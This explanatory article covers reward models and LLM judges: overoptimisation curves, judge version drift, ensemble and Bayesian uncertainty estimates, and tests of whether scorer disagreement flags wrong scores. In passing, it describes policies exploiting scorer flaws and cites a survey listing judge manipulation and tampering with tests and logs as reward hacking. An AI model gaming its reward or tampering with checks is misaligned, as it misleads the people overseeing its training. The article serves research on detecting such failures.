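# Disagreement and entropy as signs that a reward model or judge has become unreliable

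## What are learned scorers, and how do they become unreliable?

A learned scorer is a model that rates the outputs of another model. Developers use scorers to train language models, compare them, and pick the best of several answers, because human graders are too slow and expensive to rate so many outputs. But a scorer learns its standards from a limited sample, and scores that tracked quality on that sample can stop tracking it later. Researchers look for signs of this in the disagreement between scorers and in entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

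### From preferences to a policy

The standard scorer in language-model training is the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that its author still revises, sets out the usual recipe. Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer takes a language model, attaches a small output layer that gives a single number r(x, y) for a response y, and adjusts the weights until the numbers account for the annotators' choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

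P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A 1-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while a pair in which it trails by 2 adds 2.13, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly influence training most. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable until they are on a common scale.

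The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The simplest way to use a reward model with the policy is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the weights using the reward model's scores for sampled responses. It makes responses that score better than expected more probable and the others less probable, and it limits how far each update can go. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses less compute to estimate the expected score. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

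All of these methods move the policy away from where it started, and the distance is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats (units of natural logarithm) when choosing among 1,000 responses and about 10 when choosing among 60,000. PPO and GRPO often include a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, so that it maximises its score minus β times the divergence. Lambert notes that this penalty has become less common as developers have turned to training on exact checkers, such as answer keys for mathematics, and that many reasoning runs now omit it.

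Two other scorers appear in this loop. A value model predicts the total reward still to come from a partial response. PPO uses this prediction to decide what counts as better than expected at each token. The value model's training targets change as the policy changes. A judge is a language model that grades responses or picks the better of two, usually by following written instructions. Developers use judges to run benchmarks, to produce preference pairs in place of human annotators, and to grade responses against a rubric during training. Reward models still tend to outperform judges on benchmarks built for reward models, according to Lambert, but a judge needs no training set of its own and is quick to set up.

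### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022; published at ICML 2023) reports the classic measurement of what happens when a policy is optimized hard against an imperfect reward model. The models were of the GPT-3 generation, so the numbers are dated, but later studies still copy the design.

Tracking true quality through a whole training run would have required many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a gold scorer instead. This was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as true quality. The gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against one of the small reward models, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded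 both that model's score and the gold score for the policy's outputs throughout. The policy was not optimised directly against the gold score.

They plotted both against the square root of the KL divergence. The small reward model's score keeps climbing. The gold score climbs with it for a while, falls behind, reaches a peak and then declines. Past the peak the policy is getting worse while its score still rises, and this is overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold curves fit two short formulas:

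- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how fast they erode. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the peak quality and how far the policy can move before quality starts to fall. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More preference data also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the curve out to n = 60,000.

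One reason the curves separate is selection. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise. Picking the highest-scoring responses then favors both responses with high quality and responses with high noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the share of an apparent gain that is real, on average, equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. With equal variances of quality and noise, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This happens even on responses like those in the training data. But in this model true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so selection explains the gap between the curves but not the decline in true quality.

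Quality can decline only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a more general form of this pattern, in which strong optimisation drives the policy into regions where the scorer saw few examples and superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. Gao and colleagues expected this movement to account for most of β, but that is their interpretation of the curves, and they ran no experiment to separate its effect from that of selection.

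The design also misses labels that misstate what people want, because it captures only errors in learning from the labels. The 2022 paper considered its models too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose, and warned that its formulas might break once models could. Wang and colleagues now list manipulating judges and tampering with tests and logs as forms of reward hacking.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. It changed how far the policy went but not the gold score at any given distance, though they cautioned that this could depend on their settings. A limit on KL divergence is therefore most useful when one knows roughly where the gold score peaks, which depends on the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-scorer design with a gold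 model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. A budget much above log M therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimisation.

Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve explained 95 to 99% of the variance in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, a plain log M fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the fact that it is flat. Increasing the data 500-fold raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6, so collecting more preferences before training starts moves the peak out slowly.

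### Scorers that change

Selection and movement both require a policy optimising against the scorer. A scorer can also become unreliable because it has changed, even if the outputs it scores stay the same. This is mostly a problem with judges, which often run on another company's servers.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models grade a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation. Moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 changed 59% of the top-30% selection, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a tailored rationale for each proposal, so the written justifications did not reveal the problem.

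Updates also don't change agreement in a predictable direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version updates on essay scoring. A standard agreement statistic rose by 0.025–0.059 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.090–0.128 from 4.5 to 4.6.

A judge's scores may change for reasons other than a change in its weights. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, a Gemini judge graded the same 150 answers twice. Of the 75 it first labelled as endorsing a biased statement, 24 lost that label the second time, and no answer gained it. The likely cause was the command-line program that sent the requests, which had updated itself between rounds and begun to put about 520 extra tokens in front of the grading prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that when scores drop, an operator cannot tell from the scores alone whether the system under test has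 got worse or the judge has changed.

### Uncertainty and the three warning signals

A scorer's errors would do less harm if it came with a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty, which has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so a reward model trained on short chat answers has a lot of it when scoring a forty-page contract. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels, and more data does not remove it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put the typical agreement rate between human annotators at 60 to 75%. Where people split evenly over two responses, even a perfect reward model can only give each a 50% chance of being preferred.

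Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can produce the same average prediction. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, gives the standard way to separate them. The total variance of a predicted preference is the variance between the predictions of different plausible models (the epistemic part) plus the average variance within each model's prediction (the aleatoric part). If two reward models both give response A a 50% chance of beating response B, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one model gives A a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of that total is epistemic. More preference data could resolve the models' disagreement in the second case but would not reduce the uncertainty in the first.

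The usual Bradley-Terry setup attributes all label noise to the comparison and treats the underlying reward as fixed. *RewardUQ* explains that, under that assumption, any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Other reward models output a variance along with the score, and the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) interprets that variance as a measure of ambiguity in the human data.

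Researchers have three main warning signals. The first is disagreement within an ensemble, measured as the spread of the scores that several scorers give the same output. A wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine what the score should be. The second is agreement between separately built scorers, such as judges from different companies, which is a check on whether a verdict depends on the quirks of one model. The third is entropy, which can describe either the policy or a judge's verdict. A sharp fall in the policy's entropy may mean that it has converged on one trick that scores well. The entropy of a judge's verdict shows how evenly the judge spreads its probability over the possible grades.

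None of these signals needs new human labels, which is most of their appeal. A real training run has no gold curve, so the developer sees only the rising score and has to guess where the peak was. Labelling enough outputs to find out is rarely possible. For one best-of-n experiment, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million responses, and scored them all in about 700 hours of GPU time. No annotation team could label outputs that fast, but a second or third scorer can rate every output during the run. The extra scorers cannot supply outside information, however, so if they all overrate the same response, their scores will agree and disagreement will not reveal the error.

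## How is disagreement between scorers measured?

The meaning of a given amount of disagreement depends on what the scorers have in common. Two scorers that share a language model and a training set can differ only because of randomness in training, while scorers from different companies can differ in almost everything. More diverse ensembles require more resources, so most methods in use compromise on diversity.

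### Building an ensemble

A reward model consists of a language model, called the backbone, and an output layer, called the head. The backbone turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding, which the head uses to compute a score. The ensemble that needs the least compute and storage attaches several heads to one frozen backbone. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with one head on about 50,000 preference pairs, then added nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained only the heads. Each head has just 2,048 weights, so the ensemble takes up 9.34 GB on disk, while ten separate models would need about 90 GB. The initial fine-tuning took 51 hours, and training the heads took another 7.

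Linear heads on a frozen backbone tend to converge when trained on the same pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss is then convex and, given plenty of noisy data, has a single lowest point. Any spread that remains after long training reflects unfinished training rather than a lack of data. *RewardUQ* therefore uses 20 heads with hidden layers and adds a penalty that holds each head near its own random starting weights. The heads agree where the preference data are informative enough to outweigh the penalty, and keep their random differences elsewhere.

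*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes another way to make the heads differ, by giving each one a contribution from a random network. If the contribution is too small, the heads remain nearly alike, and if it is too large, it outweighs the learned reward. Extra heads add little, as going from 10 to 100 only raised the average best-of-16 result on four visual benchmarks from 56.1 to 56.6, which is within the usual variation between training seeds on any one benchmark.

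A shared backbone can also be trained rather than frozen. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three linear heads together with their shared backbone and compared this ensemble with one made of three separate reward models. Policies trained against either ensemble reached similar gold scores, and the shared version needed one pass over the data instead of three. The reward models had only 1.3 billion parameters and came from the older OPT family.

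Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let the members differ inside the backbone as well. The original weights stay frozen, and each member learns a correction to the weight matrices, stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and rank 16, the correction has 65,536 parameters, 1.6% of the original. *RewardUQ* uses eight such adapters. Members built this way can still become nearly identical. *POETS* (2026) addresses this risk in ensembles of policies by giving the shared backbone and the adapters separate learning rates. In its best configuration, the divergence between members nearly peaked after 5% of the training budget and then slowly shrank. If reward models behave similarly, the amount of disagreement depends partly on a training setting, and a threshold chosen for one ensemble won't carry over to another.

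The next step up is to fine-tune the whole model several times. The runs can use different bootstrap samples or different random seeds, which change the head's starting weights and the order of the data. A bootstrap sample contains as many pairs as the original data set but is drawn with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the original pairs.

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model still share everything it learned in pretraining. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times. That gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The models had similar accuracy on held-out data. For summarisation, the largest ones (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.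 But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they didn't. These are small models by current standards, and few developers can afford to repeat pretraining at today's scale.

The practical alternative is to combine models that other organisations have already pretrained. *BaseReward* (2025) built an ensemble on Qwen and InternVL backbones, and found that adding a third model trained only on text raised the average on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. The combined score became more accurate, but this doesn't show that the members' disagreement became more informative. Different model families also learn from overlapping text and similar preference data, so they may still share errors.

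Some ensembles are designed to disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fitted eight reward models so that the share of models preferring a response would match the share of people preferring it. Their disagreement reproduces disagreement among annotators, so it is aleatoric rather than epistemic.

### Estimates from a single model

Two common substitutes need only one trained model. The first, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random units of the network during scoring as well as during training, when dropout is normally used, so repeated scores for the same response differ. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random masks just before the last layer of a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is a multiple of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),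 where π₀ is the starting policy, plus a term that depends only on x. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) used a related method with four partly overlapping submodels, though for simulated robots rather than language.

The second substitute is a Bayesian linear head. The score is θᵀz, where z is the embedding and θ the head's weights. Instead of a single best θ, the method keeps a normal distribution over plausible values, centred on the best fit. A Laplace approximation supplies the width of that distribution from the curvature of the loss, since a sharply curved loss leaves little room for other values. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* uses, the uncertainty of a score is

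u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are small. Suppose 99 training pairs differ by 1 in one feature, no pair differs in a second feature, and λ = 1. A response with a value of 1 in only the first feature has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1, while a response with a value of 1 in only the second has an uncertainty of 1. The method therefore flags responses that are unusual in features on which the training pairs never differed.

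However, the formula treats the embedding z as fixed. If the backbone maps a good and a bad response to almost the same z, their scores and uncertainties will be almost the same too. Applying the approximation to adapters inside the backbone would help, but it takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the exact curvature is infeasible to compute even for adapter weights alone, and that the existing approximation needs an extra backward pass through the model at test time.

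A single model can also learn to output an interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. A held-out data set is then used to calculate how wide the interval must be to contain the true reward at a chosen rate. The basic guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which is no longer true once the policy moves away from its starting point. The interval's width also includes noise in the ratings, so it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty alone.

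### Ensembles of value models

Value models add a difficulty because their training targets can contain their own predictions. A typical target is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next state. In an ensemble, each member can use its own prediction (independent targets), or all members can use the same one, such as the lowest (shared targets).

Earlier work on control tasks found that the choice between independent and shared targets matters a great deal. In a small test problem in *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), independent targets gave a wider spread in states that led towards regions with little data, as an uncertainty estimate should. On harder benchmarks, training with shared minimum targets did not produce successful policies, although the code differed in only two lines. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023)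 reports that shared targets do well on simulated locomotion but are too pessimistic for maze navigation.

In those settings each value network starts from its own random weights. Value models for language usually start from the same pretrained checkpoint, and *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that two of them trained on the same data behaved almost identically. Liu and colleagues therefore split the responses to every prompt between the two models. They could have given each model different prompts instead, but they warn that models familiar with different questions can diverge in unstable ways. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the two models' values, which is half the gap between them. Using more than two models brought no comparable gain.

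### The statistics

Suppose three reward models, already on a common scale, score two responses to the same prompt.

| | Response A | Response B | B's lead | Chance that B is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Scorer 2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Scorer 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 49% |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 22 points |

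A developer who looked only at the means would treat A and B as equally good. The standard deviations, 0.08 for A and 0.99 for B, show that the scorers agree about A but disagree about B, whose mean is raised by a high score from Scorer 1. The developer can't tell from these numbers whether B is a good response that the other two scorers undervalue or a bad one that exploits a flaw in Scorer 1.

The table divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of scorers, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) does in its definition of disagreement. *RewardUQ* divides by one less than that number, which gives 0.10 and 1.21. The difference matters for small ensembles and nearly disappears for large ones. Small ensembles also give noisy estimates. If the scorers' errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of a standard deviation is almost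 half its true value with three scorers and about a sixth with 20.

The range is the highest score minus the lowest, which is 0.2 for A and 2.1 for B. It is easy to read, but it grows with the size of the ensemble. For normally distributed errors, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations with three scorers and 3.7 with 20, so ranges from ensembles of different sizes aren't comparable.

Other statistics compare how scorers rank responses. The share of flipped preferences is how often two scorers disagree about which of two responses is better. In the table, Scorers 2 and 3 agree but Scorer 1 disagrees with both, so two of the three pairs of scorers disagree. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the largest summarisation models disagreed on 14% of summary pairs when they shared a pretraining seed and on 22% when they didn't.

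Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is the share of response pairs that two scorers order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Without ties, it equals 1 − 2f, where f is the flip rate, the share of pairs ordered oppositely. Flip rates of 14% and 22% therefore correspond to correlations of 0.72 and 0.56. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses τ over 100 responses per prompt to check that its eight reward models are distinct. Eisenstein and colleagues used a similar measure, Spearman's correlation, while training a summarisation policy. They sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and found that the reward models' rankings grew less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

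Rank statistics don't depend on a scorer's units, but they require several responses to each prompt and measure how well two scorers agree across those responses, rather than how much they disagree about one. They also ignore how strongly a scorer prefers one response to another. A developer deciding whether to trust the score of a single response needs the standard deviation or range of the scorers' scores for it, and both depend on the scorers' units.

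### Putting scores on a common scale

The usual first step is to convert each scorer's scores to z-scores. The developer computes the mean and standard deviation of the scorer's scores on a fixed reference set, for which responses from the initial policy are a natural choice, then subtracts that mean from every later score and divides by the standard deviation. If Scorer 1 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 10 becomes 3. If Scorer 2 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 1.5 also becomes 3. The raw scores are 8.5 apart, but each is three standard deviations above that scorer's mean on the reference set. The set has to stay fixed during training because recomputing the means from the current policy's responses would make the average z-score always zero and hide how far the policy had moved.

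Z-scores do not correct for offsets that vary by prompt, which can arise in reward models trained on comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so a scorer can add one constant C(x) to all its scores for prompt x and a different constant for the next prompt without changing the loss. Suppose Scorer 1 gives two responses 2 and 1, and Scorer 2 gives them 7 and 6. They agree on the ranking and the margin, but the standard deviation of their scores is 2.5 for each response. If Scorer 2's constant is +5 on this prompt and −5 on the next, the constants cancel in its overall mean, so subtracting that mean removes neither. Afrin and Shihab show that expected disagreement, measured as a variance, is the sum of a part due to these prompt offsets and a part due to errors on individual responses. Calibrating the scorers over the whole data set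 does not automatically remove the first part.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and η is 0.01. Scores of 7 and 6 give a penalty of 0.01 × 13² = 1.69, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give a penalty of zero and leave the first term unchanged. Each reward model in the ensemble therefore learns to centre its scores for a prompt near zero. Without the penalty, a reward model with a low constant on some prompt would give the lowest score in the ensemble to almost every response to that prompt, whatever the response's quality. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook it. Reward models trained on absolute ratings don't have the free constant, though some can still give higher scores overall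 than others.

With an existing ensemble, a developer can compare how far apart each member scores two responses to the same prompt, because any constant a member adds to both scores cancels. Banerjee and colleagues did this with their ten heads. The scores for preferred responses had a median variance above 3 on all four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The preferred response's lead over the rejected one also varied substantially between heads, so constants alone could not explain the disagreement. This disagreement could still be harmless, because a head that doubled all its scores would add variance to the leads without reversing any preference. Counting how often heads prefer different responses would rule out that explanation.

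### How the methods compare

Most studies of reward models that estimate uncertainty pick one method and use it directly in training. *RewardUQ* compares four on equal terms: the 20 heads on a frozen backbone, the eight low-rank adapters, Monte Carlo dropout in a DPO policy, and the Bayesian linear head. Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The multiplier β is 2 for the frozen-backbone heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

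A prediction about a pair counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. In the example above, with β = 2 and *RewardUQ*'s standard deviations, A's interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and B's from −1.4 to 3.4, so the ensemble has no confident preference. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which a scorer is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A ranking score combines them, with w for overall accuracy:

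RS = CT/(w + α(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + αw)

At α = 0, the score depends only on how often the scorer is confident when right and when wrong, so a scorer with poor accuracy can still do well. At α = 1, the score is CT − CF, so an accurate scorer can raise it by always being confident. The comparison uses α = 0.2. Suppose a scorer is right on 80 of 100 pairs, 40 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on 4. Its ranking score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. At this accuracy, each additional confident error cancels out about 2.3 additional confident correct answers. That ratio depends on the choice of α, and a developer more worried about confident errors could rank the methods differently.

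The tests covered three preference data sets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and base models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with RewardBench for evaluation. No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but fell behind the frozen-backbone heads on one data set. The choice of base model mattered most. Some runs started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models and others from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from Skywork helped the two frozen-backbone methods most. When they started from general-purpose models, those two methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the embedding during training. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

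Calibration separated the methods less. A scorer is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual rates generally stayed below 10 percentage points. A second measure counts only cases where an interval's bound was on the wrong side of the actual rate. This error was typically below 4 points but spiked for the frozen-backbone heads on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model. A scorer can keep this second error low by making every interval very wide, so a low value means little without the confident-true rate.

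All of these figures come from a fixed benchmark, with no policy optimising against the scorers. They suggest that much of the earlier work, which mostly started from general-purpose models, got weaker uncertainty estimates than it could have. But a better starting model has a drawback for frozen-backbone ensembles, because the more of the judgement that comes from the shared backbone, the less the heads can reveal about its mistakes.

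## How well does disagreement detect wrong scores?

Average disagreement over many responses might help a developer detect that the policy has moved to outputs the scorers never learned to judge, and there is good evidence that this average rises during training. Disagreement on a single response has been only a moderate guide to whether that response's score is wrong.

### Disagreement over a training run

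The evidence on averages comes mainly from a 2023 study in which Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 small T5 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article. Accuracy on held-out data varied little within each group of models, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

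The models differed much more in which responses they picked. When two reward models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, at every size and for both Reddit summaries and assistant replies. Two random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance.

Eisenstein and colleagues also scored each pick with the other reward models. The model that made the pick scored it highest, models with the same pretraining seed scored it lower, and models with a different seed scored it lower still. Larger models did not close the gap. Some of the gap is the selection effect, since a model with different errors does not overrate the same responses. Models with the same pretraining seed were a weaker check because they shared some of the picking model's errors.

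The fall in rank correlation during reinforcement learning fits the same pattern, because models with different pretraining seeds agreed much less about the policy's responses than models with the same seed. So optimisation does lead a policy to produce responses that equally accurate scorers disagree about.

The rank correlation between scorers can also fall because the policy's responses have become more similar in quality. Suppose the true quality of several responses to a prompt has a variance of 3, and each scorer adds independent errors with a variance of 1. Two scorers' scores then have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If training reduces the variance of quality to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5, although neither scorer has become less accurate. The standard deviation of the scorers' scores for each response would stay the same. A developer who tracks both measures can therefore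 tell whether the scorers' errors have grown or the responses have merely become harder to rank.

A larger ensemble does not make its average score safe to train on. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned from the average verdict of four language models, which were the policy itself and three models from different developers. The average kept rising after accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had begun to fall.

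### What to expect from a single response

Disagreement among scorers is probably only a modest guide to wrong scores. If the scorers' errors on every response were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the spread of their scores would contain no information about the error in their average, because the mean and standard deviation of a normal sample are independent. Disagreement can predict that error only if some responses are harder to score than others, so that both the spread and the typical error are larger on the harder ones. Even then, it predicts the error imprecisely, because large errors on a hard response sometimes cancel out in the average.

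Disagreement can also be high on a good response. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) report that ten reward models, trained on the same data with the same settings, gave widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. One possible reason is the free constant in Bradley-Terry scores. Because of this constant, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty about pairs of responses instead in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. The most direct tests of error detection also use pairs.

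### The 2022 result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran the first of these tests. They built an ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new random output layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on its own random half of the preference data. They hoped to use disagreement to reduce the number of human labels needed. If the members disagree most on comparisons that the ensemble has not yet learned to score correctly, labelling those comparisons should improve the ensemble more than labelling random ones.

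Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose up to 4,096 comparisons to label from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries. For each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. The resulting reward model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen labels. Selecting the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50% didn't help either. Gleave and Irving suspected that this rule selected pairs on which people were divided, where one more label adds little information.

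Disagreement could be a good measure of error and still fail to save labels, if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew the right answer. They trained an oracle, a reward model that had seen all the human labels, and used its predictions to label comparisons for a new ensemble. They could then measure how far the ensemble's predicted preference was from the oracle's on each comparison, and check whether the members disagreed more when the ensemble was further off.

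Disagreement among the ensemble's members was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation between the two was at most 0.36, and it improved modestly with larger models and more members. If disagreement and error followed a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so the weakness was in the spread of its members' predictions.

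Gleave and Irving blamed the shared pretrained model. Ensembles had often worked in earlier research, but mostly with models trained from scratch. A later experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues partly fits this explanation, because reward models from separate pretraining runs disagreed more. But their rank correlations compare the models' scores with one another rather than with the truth, so they don't show whether the models disagreed more where the scores were wrong.

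The negative result on labels may also depend on the task. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used uncertainty to choose which examples to label for models that grade individual reasoning steps. In that setting, ensemble disagreement and the uncertainty of a single prediction complemented each other.

### A larger test in 2026

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) report the most direct detection figures in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* They trained five preference models, which read a prompt with two responses and output the probability that one is better than the other. All five started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but each learned from a separate set of about 10,000 comparisons. A much stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the labels and served as the oracle.

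On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble's average prediction favoured the wrong response 24.3% of the time. Formenti and colleagues sorted the comparisons into tenths by the variance of the five predicted probabilities. The ensemble was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the lowest variance, and its accuracy fell steadily to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard summary of such a ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Formenti and colleagues compared variance with how close the average prediction was to 50% and with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The last column is calculated from their error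 counts.

| Signal | AUROC | Error rate in the top 10% | Share of all errors in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the five predictions | 0.670 | 40.6% | 17% |
| Closeness of the average to 50% | 0.707 | 47.5% | 20% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.654 | 39.7% | 16% |

If a developer sent the 10% of comparisons with the highest variance to human annotators, about 41% of the labels would correct an error, compared with 24% for comparisons chosen at random. But five-sixths of the errors would remain among the unchecked comparisons. The rule would also flag about 8% of correct predictions (the false-alarm rate).

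Such an alarm is less useful when errors are rare. If the ensemble were wrong on only 5% of comparisons and the rule's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only 10% of the flagged comparisons would be errors. An accurate scorer therefore needs a better detector than an inaccurate one for its flags to be equally reliable.

Closeness of the average prediction to 50% did better than disagreement, even though it doesn't require the members to disagree at all. Disagreement also depends partly on the average prediction. A preference model turns an internal score into a probability with the function σ, whose slope is p(1 − p), so the same difference in internal scores produces a wider spread of probabilities near 50% than near the extremes. A standard deviation of 0.4 in the internal scores becomes about 10 percentage points when the average prediction is 50%, but under 4 points when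 it is 90%. Some of disagreement's AUROC of 0.670 may therefore come from the average prediction being close to 50%. Comparing only pairs with the same average prediction would show what disagreement adds.

Many of the errors near 50% may also be harmless. If two responses are almost equally good, the oracle's choice between them is partly noise, and a reward model that ranks them the other way does little damage in training. A detector can score well by finding these near-ties, but the errors that matter most for overoptimisation are those where the scorer is confident and wrong.

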